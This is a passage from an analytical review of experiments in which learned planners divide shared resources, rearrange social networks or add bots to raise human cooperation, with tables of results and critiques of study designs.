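The weight w ranges from 0 to 1. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and at w = 0 the shares are proportional to what people returned. A screenshot in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows how fast the pool can shrink. Each of the four players receives 50 flowers from a full pool, but together they return only 42, which grow to 58.8. The table shows what each rule would offer next.

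| Player | Returned | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

Equal shares encourage free riding. Suppose all four players have been returning 71 percent of a full pool, and one of them now keeps all 50 of her flowers. She gains 35.7 flowers immediately. The pool drops to 150, so she is offered 37.5 flowers in the next round instead of 50. The smaller pool will also reduce what the group receives in later rounds, but the other players bear three quarters of that loss.

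Proportional shares remove this temptation but create a poverty trap. Players 2 and 3 in the table receive nothing, so they have nothing to return and receive nothing in the next round either. A single selfish or careless round therefore excludes a player for the rest of the game. Players who return little also receive less to return next time. Koster and colleagues compare this to cuts in unemployment benefit that leave people too ill to look for work. The pool may survive, but often only one player is still using it, so cooperation has ended.

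### What the learned planner achieved

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups. Forty groups played under each of the three fixed rules, and the other forty played under a planner trained only on simulated players.

| | Surplus | Gini coefficient | Pool survived to round 40 | Survived with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
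| Proportional | highest of the fixed rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | none |
| Learned planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The last cell is uncertain because the paper gives 55 percent as a share of the surviving games, which would be 36 percent of all games. But 65 percent of the 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games is 55 percent of 26, whereas 22 is exactly 55 percent of 40. The figure therefore probably refers to all games. On either reading, the planner kept all four players in the game at least 36 percent of the time, while the proportional rule never did.

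The Gini coefficients in the first two rows are low because most of those groups ran out of flowers early, which left everyone equally badly off. The learned planner was hardly better than the proportional rule on survival alone, but more people remained in the game and shared in the proceeds. Among the planner's games that lasted to the end, those with a larger surplus were also more equal, although its objective did not include equality.

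Koster and colleagues then studied how the planner did this and found that it divided the flowers more equally when the pool was large. To check that the pool's size caused this, they gave the planner false readings of it in games with simulated players. The planner became more punitive when the reading was low and more generous when it was high.

The planner also punished defectors briefly, typically offering them nothing for one to five rounds and then readmitting them with a more generous offer. The proportional rule resembles grim trigger, the game-theory strategy of never cooperating again after a single defection. The planner's behaviour is closer to generous tit-for-tat, which punishes defection but soon forgives it. Forgiving defectors helps in this game because an excluded player adds nothing to the pool.

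Koster and colleagues also argue that the planner coaxes people into giving. Under the proportional rule, the size of an offer depends on what the player returned in the previous round. Under the learned planner, it was most strongly related to what the player returned in the same round, after receiving the offer. Koster and colleagues interpret this as people reciprocating generosity. But players can't return more flowers than they were offered, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns even if people felt no gratitude. The evidence for coaxing is therefore weaker than the evidence for brief exclusion.

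### Turning the planner into a formula

The learned planner is a neural network with a memory of the game so far, and nobody can write down its rule in a form that players could check. Koster and colleagues therefore tried to capture its main pattern in a formula. They kept the mix of equal and proportional shares but let the weight depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

Of the many values of k tried on simulated players, k = 22 gave the largest surplus. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what happens to a player who returned nothing in the last round while the other three returned equal amounts.

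| Pool | w | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 | 53.2 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so an offer of less than one excludes them. With this formula, the defector's offer falls below one flower when the pool is under about 169. The formula readmits her when the pool recovers. If the pool is at 160 and the other three return 90 percent of what they get, the pool is full again one round later and she receives 50 flowers, enough for her to make a real contribution. According to Koster and colleagues, the high exponent succeeds because a rule that shared equally at lower levels would readmit people sooner but with offers too small for them to take part properly.

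Under the formula, an excluded player cannot affect how long she stays out. She has to wait for the other three to refill the pool, and if they keep too much, she never gets back in. The "brief exclusion" that follows a defection therefore lasts a round or two if the group cooperates well, but it might last for the rest of the game if the group is already struggling.

In the second experiment, 40 groups played under each of three managers: the proportional rule, the simple formula and the learned planner. The formula and the planner both produced a larger surplus than the proportional rule and kept more players active. The experiment found no difference in surplus between the formula and the planner, though with 40 groups each it could easily have missed a small one. The formula left players more equal than either of the other managers did.

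For the third experiment, the researchers trained new simulated players on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the formula. They then trained a second planner on these players and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each. This time the learned planner produced a larger surplus, and the formula again left players more equal. Someone therefore has to decide whether a larger surplus matters more than equality, and the size of the surplus can't settle that. A planner whose objective is the surplus will always select the larger surplus, even if it leaves players less equal.

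The fourth experiment tested whether the effect would fade as players got used to the planner. Eighty groups played three games in a row, under either the second planner or the proportional rule. Surplus was larger under the planner in all three games and grew from the first to the third, while surplus under the proportional rule shrank. This is good evidence that people don't quickly learn to exploit the planner.

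The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The players under the proportional rule had read in an extended explanation that the group could keep 29 percent of each offer indefinitely, and that any one of them could be better off by taking more. Some may have treated the second point as advice. The experiment did not include the simple formula, so it is unknown whether that would also improve with experience.

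### Did players prefer the simple rule?

After the second and third experiments, players rated their manager in a questionnaire. In the third, players under the formula rated their manager as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than players under the learned planner did. They were also more eager to play with the same manager again, even though the learned planner had produced a larger surplus. One possible explanation is that people prefer a simple rule to an opaque one.

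The instructions make this conclusion doubtful, because the two groups differed in both the rule they played under and what they knew about it. Players under the formula had read that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field was full, and to favour those who had returned the most when it wasn't. Players under the learned planner had read only its aim, that all players should "make the maximum amount of money possible". Koster and colleagues state that they made this text less informative on purpose. Each player also played under only one manager, so nobody compared the two as the voters in the 2022 study had.

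People liked a simple formula with an explanation better than a learned planner with a statement of its aim, but the ratings don't show how much of the difference came from the explanation. To find out, the researchers could have told some players under the formula only its aim, and given some players under the learned planner a rough description, such as "the manager shares more equally when the field is full and stops giving for a few rounds to people who return nothing". If this description had raised the planner's ratings to the formula's level, the planner's poor ratings would have been mostly due to a failure to explain it.

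Even the question about how easy the policy was to understand may not measure simplicity. In the 2022 study, where nobody explained any rule, players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than an equal split, the simplest possible rule. Koster and colleagues call this result incongruous. Perhaps people say they understand a rule when the game went well under it. The 2025 fairness ratings may also have another cause, since the formula left players more equal.

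The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between the two managers, because only the formula can be explained exactly. An organisation that adopts the learned planner would probably give people an explanation close to the vague one in the experiment. The case for the formula doesn't depend on the questionnaire if it produces nearly the same surplus with more equality, and people can check whether the manager is following it.

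The instructions could also have affected how much people returned, which complicates the surplus comparisons in the second and third experiments. If an explanation helps people cooperate, the learned planner did well despite its vague instructions, and its true advantage over the formula is larger than measured. In the first experiment, players received no description of any manager's strategy, so the finding that the learned planner beat three fixed rules avoids this problem and is the least confounded in the study.

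### How far the results reach

All the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers collected no information about age, gender or other characteristics, so they can't say whether the planner works better for some groups than others. They also left out the roughly one in ten games in which a player dropped out. That is reasonable for a laboratory study, but an organisation could not ignore the people who leave.

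The game also gives the manager unusual power. In a real fishery, boats take what they can catch, and the authorities have to find out how much that was. In the game, players can keep only what the manager offers them, and the manager sees exactly what each of them returns. Koster and colleagues compare this to a planner who can set quotas, and note that it differs from the classic problem in which people draw freely from a common resource. Excluding a defector in the game uses no resources and always works. A manager relying on incomplete catch reports would sometimes exclude the wrong crew, and crews would have a reason to hide their catch.

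They also write that success in a stylised game doesn't guarantee that the same principles would work in more natural settings. They suggest running real trials where experimenting is fairly safe, such as in amusement park queues or rewards for contributions to an online community. Much less is at stake there than with pay or welfare benefits, where a week without an offer could mean a missed rent payment.

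### A network of local pools, in simulation only

In most organisations, people draw on different pools of resources. A member of staff might share one budget with her team and another with a project group, and some people belong to many more groups than others. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied how a planner might divide resources in such a network. Their results come entirely from simulation and use no data on human behaviour.

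In its standard form, the model has 50 simulated individuals. Each is the centre of a pool shared with her direct contacts. Those who cooperate contribute to their own pool and to the pools of all their contacts. Contributions grow by 50 percent up to a limit, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals tend to copy contacts who earn more than they do. Cooperating requires at least one unit for each pool an individual belongs to, so anyone who becomes too poor can no longer cooperate.

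The two basic rules failed much as they had with people. Under equal shares, cooperation and wealth fell to almost zero. Under proportional shares, only about half of the individuals cooperated, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to almost 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, in 200-step tests on networks where a few individuals have many contacts.

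The planner needed help to find this solution. When it learned without help, cooperation averaged 5 percent, and none of eight training runs passed 90 percent. When it began by imitating the equal and proportional rules as "teachers", cooperation averaged 61 percent. When Oin and colleagues added a third teacher, seven of eight runs succeeded. This teacher was a version of the pool-dependent formula from the 2025 study, which people had drawn from another learned planner.

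Oin and colleagues also extracted a simple rule more systematically. For each pool, they calculated which mix of three basic rules (equal shares, proportional shares, and giving everything to the person at the centre) came closest to the planner's decision. They then averaged each rule's weight over pools whose members were about equally wealthy. In networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, the weight on proportional shares was between 0.87 and 0.99 in all but the poorest pools, where it fell to 0.55 and the weight on equal shares rose to 0.40.

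This is nearly the reverse of the formula that worked with people, where the manager shared equally when resources were plentiful and concentrated them on contributors when they were scarce. In the simulation, the planner shared more equally when the members of a pool were poor. The manager's rule depends on the size of the pool, while the planner's depends on its members' savings. Simulated members who run out of savings can't cooperate at all, so protecting the poor helps the planner keep cooperation going. Sharing equally in good times is therefore not a general law of cooperation, and a designer who copied it from the flower game into a different setting could make things worse.

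A second extracted rule also considered how many contacts the central person had. When that person had two contacts, the rule sometimes gave them almost half of the pool outright. With three contacts, the division was almost purely proportional. With seven or more, the weight on equal shares rose as high as 0.32, which spread resources from well-connected people to their neighbours.

Oin and colleagues tested both extracted rules and the planner on new networks for 20,000 steps instead of 200. The planner did worse than it had in training. In two of the four types of network, cooperation rose and then declined, and inequality increased sharply. The first extracted rule did well only where everyone had the same number of contacts. The second kept cooperation high in all four types, with about as much inequality as there would be if everyone cooperated and all pools were shared equally. It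 also worked well when the researchers changed the growth rate, the size of the network and other settings.

This is probably because averaging removed behaviour specific to the networks the planner was trained on and kept only the broad pattern. If this holds more widely, extracting a simple rule can make a planner more reliable as well as easier to inspect. However, the second rule consists of 46 sets of weights, so it would be much harder to explain to the people it affects than the one-line formula.

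Tacchetti and colleagues point out that results from simulated agents are only as good as the model of behaviour behind them. The individuals here follow one fixed formula for copying their neighbours and can't form or end connections. Real employees might object to a colleague with fewer contacts getting half a budget outright, and someone who dislikes how the planner divides a pool might try to join another pool.

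## Changing who deals with whom and what they know of each other

A manager who has no say over pay or budgets can often still decide who works with whom and how much colleagues see of one another's work. Online platforms do something similar when they suggest contacts or rank a feed. Contacts affect cooperation because they determine who benefits from it and because people adjust to the behaviour of those around them.

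Experiments on contacts usually place the players in a network. Each player is linked to some of the others, her neighbours, and makes one choice per round that applies to all of them. If she cooperates, she pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gets 0.10. If she defects, she pays nothing and her neighbours get nothing from her. Two linked cooperators therefore each gain 0.05 per round, while a cooperator linked to a defector loses 0.05 and the defector gains 0.10.

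Behaviour also spreads between linked players. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) found that both cooperation and selfishness were contagious in relatively fixed networks. When players had more control over their links, only selfishness was contagious. Players in those networks were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, perhaps because they hoped to attract new partners.

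The shape of a fixed network seems to matter less. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared groups of 24 people in five kinds of network, from separate cliques to random links, and found no significant difference in average contributions. A planner therefore can't expect much from choosing a good network and leaving it fixed. The more promising experiments change the links in response to what people do.

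### Separating defectors from cooperators

The older remedy lets cooperators get away from defectors. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often. Players tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. Nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30 (Harvard Gazette, 2011).

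Being able to move is not enough by itself to increase cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people change neighbours only by moving around a grid, and this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating the defectors next to them.

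Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether simple programs (bots) could speed up the sorting. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of the network game. In most conditions, each person was also linked to one bot, which could offer them a chance to make or break a link with someone else, and they could ignore the offer. The table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over eight groups per condition.

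| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Helping people leave defectors worked best. Cooperation ended highest in that condition, even though it happened to start lowest. The approach worked even when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots.

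The bots' attempt to introduce people to cooperators failed badly because they made the offer to everyone, including defectors. One player could create a link without the other's agreement, so defectors could attach themselves to cooperators, who then had to pay for more people and had less reason to keep cooperating.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation, using a more careful rule. It left defectors and linked itself to cooperators. If one of these cooperators had a defecting neighbour, the bot offered her a chance to drop that neighbour. It introduced her to another cooperator only when all her neighbours cooperated. Introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's actions, so they can help if they come after links to defectors are cut.

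### A planner that keeps defectors in contact

In both of these studies, cooperators protected themselves by cutting ties with defectors. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) let a planner find its own strategy, and it learned a different one.

Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds with the same costs and benefits as above. The planner was a graph neural network, which takes the players and the links between them as input. After each round, it recommended links to make or break, based on the whole network and everyone's latest choice. Players could accept or refuse each recommendation.

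McKee and colleagues trained the planner on virtual players for up to 50 million simulated rounds. Its objective combined the players' earnings with the quality of its recommendations. A virtual player's chance of cooperating depended on her disposition, her number of neighbours, and the number and share of them who cooperated. It did not depend on what she could earn by defecting, so training gave the planner no incentive to make defection unprofitable.

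The researchers compared the learned planner with three others. One never changed the network, and one recommended changing a random 30 percent of the possible links. The third followed a clustering rule, modelled on Shirado and Christakis, that first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to one another. Across all four conditions, 69.5 percent of players cooperated at the start.

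| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering rule | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the learned planner raised cooperation above its starting level. The next table shows how often it recommended a change when it had the chance.

| Latest choices of the two players | Make a missing link | Break an existing link |
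|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

The planner gave defectors a chance early in the game and protected cooperators later, a change the middle row doesn't show. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with cooperators in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. The planner also recommended breaking more of the mixed links as the game went on.

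These recommendations produced a well-connected core of almost entirely cooperators and a periphery of mostly defectors. The defectors in the periphery had few neighbours, but nearly all of those neighbours cooperated. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators under these recommendations, whereas under the clustering rule their advantage gradually disappeared.

An example shows why such a position might still change someone's behaviour. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 per round, while a cooperator with twelve neighbours, nine of whom cooperate, earns 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The defector therefore has no financial reason to change, but cooperating would cost her only 0.20, compared with 0.60 if she had twelve neighbours. Shirado and Christakis had found that people cooperated less when they had more neighbours, and more when a larger share of those neighbours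 cooperated, so a small, cooperative neighbourhood is favourable in both respects. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness and a wish to conform also contribute.

As with the flower game, the researchers checked whether a simple rule could replace the neural network. They wrote a rule by hand that imitated the network using only the players' latest choices and the round number. It recommended breaking a mixed link with a probability of 4.8 percent in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the learned planner had. An organisation that wanted this strategy could therefore use a rule that anyone can read.

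Both planners also created unusually dense networks, but two further experiments showed that density alone doesn't explain the result. In 12 groups, a planner matched the learned planner's density but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. In 13 groups, a planner created as many links as possible, and cooperation fell steeply.

It is less certain that keeping defectors in contact generally works better than separating them. Cooperation ended at 79.4 percent under separation in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, but it declined under McKee and colleagues' version of separation. The two studies differed in the number of rounds, the website used to recruit participants, and whether the advice came from bots in the network or from a planner outside it. The comparison groups also played before the learned planner's groups, because their behaviour supplied the data for the virtual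 players. The learned planner clearly outperformed one version of the clustering rule, but a different version might do better.

Players could refuse a recommendation, but they evidently could not look for partners themselves, since no links changed in the fixed network, where the planner recommended nothing. The planner therefore determined which choices they had. McKee and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people opt out of the planner altogether. Opting out would matter more in a workplace, where a person on the periphery may lose information and chances of promotion along with her contacts. The planner used only each player's latest choice, so a similar system at work might move someone to the periphery after one bad week.

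### Showing people who contributes

A planner can also change what people know about one another without changing their links. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a video game called Clean Up. Five players collect apples in an orchard, where apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Any player can clean the river, which helps everyone, but can't pick apples while doing so.

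The 120 participants played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous, and half of the groups played the anonymous episodes first. In the identifiable episodes, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous episodes, the other players all had the same colour, and each person saw only their own bar.

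Groups cleaned more and earned more when their members were identifiable. They did this mainly by taking turns at the river, and the groups that took turns more also tended to earn more. Every group played both versions, so differences between groups can't explain the result.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, though. The identifiable version added both distinct colours and a public record of contributions, so either might have caused the difference. Players could also give up 4 points to fine someone else 40. A persistent free rider is easier to fine if other players can recognise him, so some players may have cleaned to avoid fines rather than to look good. Hughes and colleagues didn't vary the fines, and they don't claim that reputation must be the cause.

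They also trained simulated players, whose reward was the points they earned plus a term for reputation:

reputation term = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the player's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. On average α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so a player who cleaned 4 units less than average lost 10.8 points, while one who cleaned 4 units more lost 0.72. Like the human groups, the simulated groups did better when players were identifiable, which is unsurprising because the researchers had added noise to the information about contributions in the anonymous version. More interestingly, the simulated players learned to take turns, as people did, although they were not directly rewarded for it.

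In Clean Up, the researchers switched the information on and off themselves, and no learning system steered the players. But a planner could use the same method cheaply, since displaying contributions requires no bonuses. Reputation may matter most when people can't choose their partners, as in Clean Up. An abstract reprinted by Bownds (2018) describes an experiment in which players who could change their links cooperated at very high rates without information about reputation.

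Cooperation also depends on what the information emphasises. *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes an experiment with 265 people who received feedback from a virtual agent. Feedback that pointed out salient elements of the game increased cooperation, but feedback about the consequences of actions made people slightly more selfish. A planner that tries out different messages might therefore reduce cooperation even if the information it gives is accurate.

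### Adding artificial participants

Shirado and Christakis's bots helped by changing links. Bots could also join the game as contributors, in the hope that their example or their responses would make people more cooperative. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in npj Complexity in 2026) studied this in a simulation. Bots took some of the seats in groups of five, and simulated people took the rest. Each simulated person was defined only by a probability of cooperating, and those who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations under three policies for the bots.

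Under one policy, the bots always had to cooperate. Total contributions rose because the bots contributed, but the simulated people didn't become more cooperative. As in the coins game, a player gains the same amount by keeping her own money no matter how much the others put in.

Under another policy, each player controlled how often the bots around her cooperated. Players set the bots to cooperate but defected themselves. The bots had to make their own contributions, so this shifted the burden of cooperation onto them. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who could program other people's self-driving cars to let him merge, and who would lose nothing when they waited for him.

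People can behave better than this when they bear the costs of what their bots do. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that cooperation increased when people let an artificial agent play for them, though the effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. In that experiment the agent took the person's place in the game, whereas the simulated players controlled other participants whose costs they didn't bear.

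Only the third policy, under which bots copied the player, made the simulated people more cooperative. Suppose a player has k others in her group and a share ρ of them are bots that do whatever she does. If she contributes, she gets her part of her own contribution and of the bots' matching ones. With a multiplier r, cooperating pays if:

r ≥ (k + 1) / (1 + ρ × k)

In a group of five with no bots, the multiplier would have to be at least 5 for a player to get back what she contributes. If half of the others copy her, 1.67 is enough. In the coins game, which has four players and a multiplier of 1.6, cooperating breaks even when half of the other three are imitators. Each coin she gives then brings an average of 1.5 more coins into the pot, and she gets back 40 percent of those 2.5 coins, which is exactly 1 coin.

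This result depends on all the bots copying one player, the only one whose score counts in each simulated game, and that would not hold in most real groups. Suppose two people and two bots play the coins game, and everyone's earnings count. If both bots copied the same person, each coin she gave would return 1.2 coins to her. But the bots can't both copy two people who make different choices. If each person has one imitator, a coin returns only 0.8 to the giver, who would earn more by keeping it. The bots would also have to observe people's choices without error, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is unrealistic.

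In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) find that too many bots harm cooperation, whereas in Hintze and Adami's simulation more imitating bots always help. Their mathematical model places bots at random in a network where people copy successful neighbours but not bots. A moderate number of bots protects cooperators from defectors, but a larger number separates cooperators from one another and blocks the paths along which cooperation spreads. In Fu and colleagues' simulated networks, cooperation peaked when bots made up between 40 and 50 percent of participants.

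Even bots that did nothing helped somewhat, because they reduced contact between cooperators and defectors. Bots that rewarded cooperation helped more. If cooperating costs c per neighbour and gives each neighbour a benefit of b, and everyone has k neighbours, the share of rewarding bots must exceed ((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1) for cooperation to become more common than defection. With the costs and benefits of the network game and four neighbours each, this threshold is one third of all participants, compared with two thirds for bots that do nothing. The formula assumes that earnings only slightly influence whom people copy.

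The closest evidence from people is another condition in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, in which bots copied their human neighbour's previous choice and offered no changes to her links. Cooperation declined much as it did without bots. But each person had only one such bot among an average of 5.4 neighbours. Cooperating cost her about 0.27 per round, and the bot's response returned only 0.10. This result therefore doesn't refute either model, because both would need a much larger share of bots than the experiment tested.

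## Simulated people, and whether results carry over to real ones

Researchers trained the planners that divided pools and rearranged networks on simulated players before using them with people, mainly because of cost. For *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) spent about $40,000 on 1,242 ten-round coins games with people, or about $32 per game. The last stage of their planner's training used 10 million simulated games, which would have cost about $320 million with people.

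Other planners needed similar amounts of training. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) trained a planner for 4 million steps against simulated players who give more when others do, and the network planner of McKee and colleagues took up to 50 million rounds. The first flower-game planner took 500,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 simulated games, or 128 million games in total. Training with real people would also have made them play under all the bad rules that a planner tries while learning.

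### From recorded games to a planner

Koster and colleagues began the flower study by recording 537 games. People played 303 of them under simple rules, such as random offers or a mix of equal and proportional shares. The researchers then trained a rough planner on those games and used it in the other 234.

They then built virtual players, models fitted to human behaviour that take people's place while a planner trains. They used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did next from what she could see at the time. In each round the network received the four offers, the four amounts returned in the previous round and the size of the pool, and it had a memory of earlier rounds. It output the probability that the player would return each possible share of her offer. If a person returned 30 percent and the network had given that a low probability, training raised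 it.

Koster and colleagues saved many versions of this network and chose four that produced a large surplus under the hand-written rules and a small one under random offers. This favours virtual players who respond strongly to the rule, which gives a planner something to learn from but might overstate how strongly real people respond. The planner then trained only on groups drawn from these four before it faced new people.

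The virtual players predicted people's results well. In the first experiment, their results closely overlapped with people's on surplus, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The simple formula was a harder test, because none of the games used to fit the virtual players had included it. They correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the planner. They also predicted that, if allowed to continue, games would last an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under proportional shares and 32 under equal shares. People played for only 40 rounds, so that prediction remains untested.

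### Copying behaviour or inferring motives

Behavioural cloning requires no theory of what people want. The alternative is to assume that each person acts in her own interest, infer the preferences that would explain her choices, and calculate what someone with those preferences would do under a new rule.

Suppose everyone in the coins game has given half their coins in every round. A clone of one player predicts that she will give half again. Someone inferring her motives might decide that she likes giving that amount or that she likes to match the others, since both explanations fit the record. If a new rule leads the other players to give everything, she would still give 5 coins under the first explanation but 10 under the second.

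Tacchetti and colleagues write that both methods have this problem and can predict poorly outside the conditions they were fitted on. Inferring what people value is especially hard once a group has settled into a stable pattern, because people then rarely make the unusual choices that would reveal it.

In the voting study by Koster and colleagues, a planner trained on clones of human players beat one trained on simulated players who maximise their own income. This supports cloning people's behaviour over assuming a motive, but it doesn't test inferring motives from people's choices, because the researchers chose the income motive themselves.

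### A circular problem and the HCMD-zero cycle

Both methods have the same circular problem. Building a good planner requires a good model of how people will respond to it, but people can't respond to a planner that doesn't exist yet, so the researchers can only record how people behave under older and probably worse rules.

HCMD-zero (short for human-centred mechanism design, with "zero" for starting without any prior rule) goes round the circle repeatedly:

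1. New groups of four play two ten-round coins games under the current planner, and each person votes for the game she would rather play again.
2. The researchers fit one model to people's contributions and another to their votes, using the games from every cycle so far.
3. They train the planner on these models to win votes against a copy of itself.
4. They give the improved planner to new people.

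The first planner divided the pot at random. Both games in a cycle used the same planner, so they differed only because people happened to behave differently. The votes still showed which outcomes people preferred, and the planner could learn to produce them.

The designers had to decide how long to train the planner in each cycle. Longer training moves it further from the rules under which people have actually played, and towards rules for which the models are least reliable, but shorter training requires more cycles and participants. Balaguer and colleagues used 2,000 updates in most cycles and 10,000 in the last. They stopped after seven cycles and 1,656 participants, when new versions no longer won noticeably more simulated votes than earlier ones.

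The planner became stricter over successive cycles. When the three poorer players had 8 coins each and gave only 2, a rich player who gave nothing received about 17 percent of the pot after four cycles and 6.1 percent after seven. The final rule resembled the one from the earlier voting study but needed about a quarter as many human games. It won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance.

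Balaguer and colleagues also report that people's behaviour shifted as the planner changed. The second cycle's model predicted fourth-cycle players' contributions about 23 percent worse than a model fitted to data that included them, and the third cycle's model did about 14 percent worse. A shift is plausible, but the third cycle's model was also fitted to 169 groups, compared with 118 for the second's, which would improve its predictions even if behaviour had stayed the same.

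The method's main drawback is that each unfinished planner is used on real people. Balaguer and colleagues consider the method usable only where this is safe, and suggest training the planner on simulated data before the first cycle. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting from a rule that would be best for rational players.

The flower study followed the same cycle when its researchers trained their second planner on new virtual players, fitted partly to games played under the first planner. Only the second planner beat the simple formula on surplus, but its comparison used twice as many groups, which makes a small difference easier to detect. The two planners were also not tested in the same experiment, so it is uncertain how much the extra cycle helped.

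### Fast players and a slow planner

Players also adapt during training. If they and the planner learn at about the same speed, each keeps responding to what the other did earlier. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because they both step to the same side. Oin and colleagues limited the problem by keeping training episodes to 200 steps. Such short episodes can fail to reveal problems like their planner's decline in 20,000-step tests.

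Two-level training separates the speeds. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, hold the planner fixed in an inner loop while simulated players repeatedly adjust their behaviour to earn more. Only then does an outer loop update the planner, and a new set of players starts from random habits. The score for a planner with settings w is the surplus V added up over all T steps of the players' learning:

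score(w) = V₁(w) + V₂(w) + … + V_T(w)

A rule that players learn quickly can beat one that eventually produces slightly more, because every step counts. Baumann's planner, by contrast, looked only one learning step ahead. In the coins game, Balaguer and colleagues set T to 10 and updated the planner 5,000 times.

The main version of the method calculates exactly how the planner's settings affect the players' learning, which is possible only with simulated players. Another version doesn't need access to the players' learning process. It tries 256 slightly altered copies of the planner and moves the planner's settings towards those of the copies that scored well.

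Both versions were tested on 12 two-player games in which the "planner" was one of the players and maximised its own payoff. The planner matched the best alternative strategy in 11 games and clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma. So the method steers learners towards whatever goal its designer chooses, which could be the group's surplus or the designer's own profit.

Balaguer and colleagues then tested a planner, trained to increase the group's surplus, on 236 groups of people, who played ten rounds under each of two rules. The planner produced a larger surplus than equal, random or proportional division. This is notable because its simulated players were not built to imitate people and only tried to increase their own earnings. But when someone dropped out, a program making random choices replaced them, and 39 percent of all responses had to be removed from the analysis for this reason.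 The remaining people had often been responding to these random choices.

### Four ways in which transfer can fail

**People keep learning.** The flower study's fourth experiment tested this over three games, or roughly 80 rounds, and the planner's surplus grew. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster people, organisations and other algorithms adapt and make those patterns obsolete. That would imply the opposite result in many settings, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

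The two positions are compatible. The flower planner raised the group's earnings, so players who understood it better had reason to go along with it. People have more reason to resist a planner that gets extra effort from them for someone else's benefit. The experiment also took place in a single sitting, with a planner whose rule no longer changed, so it doesn't show what happens over months, when people can share what they have learned and the planner keeps updating.

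**The group moves to a new equilibrium.** Suppose one of ten colleagues always shares her notes, another shares if at least one other person does, a third if at least two others do, and so on. Sharing spreads from the first colleague until all ten share. Now suppose the second colleague changes, and shares only if at least two others do. Nothing changes while everyone is sharing. But if a holiday interrupts the sharing, only the first colleague starts again, because one person sharing is no longer enough for anyone else. A clone fitted to the weeks when everyone shared would have no example of such a collapse in its training data. Tacchetti and colleagues give the reverse example of telephones, whose adoption jumped once enough people had one.

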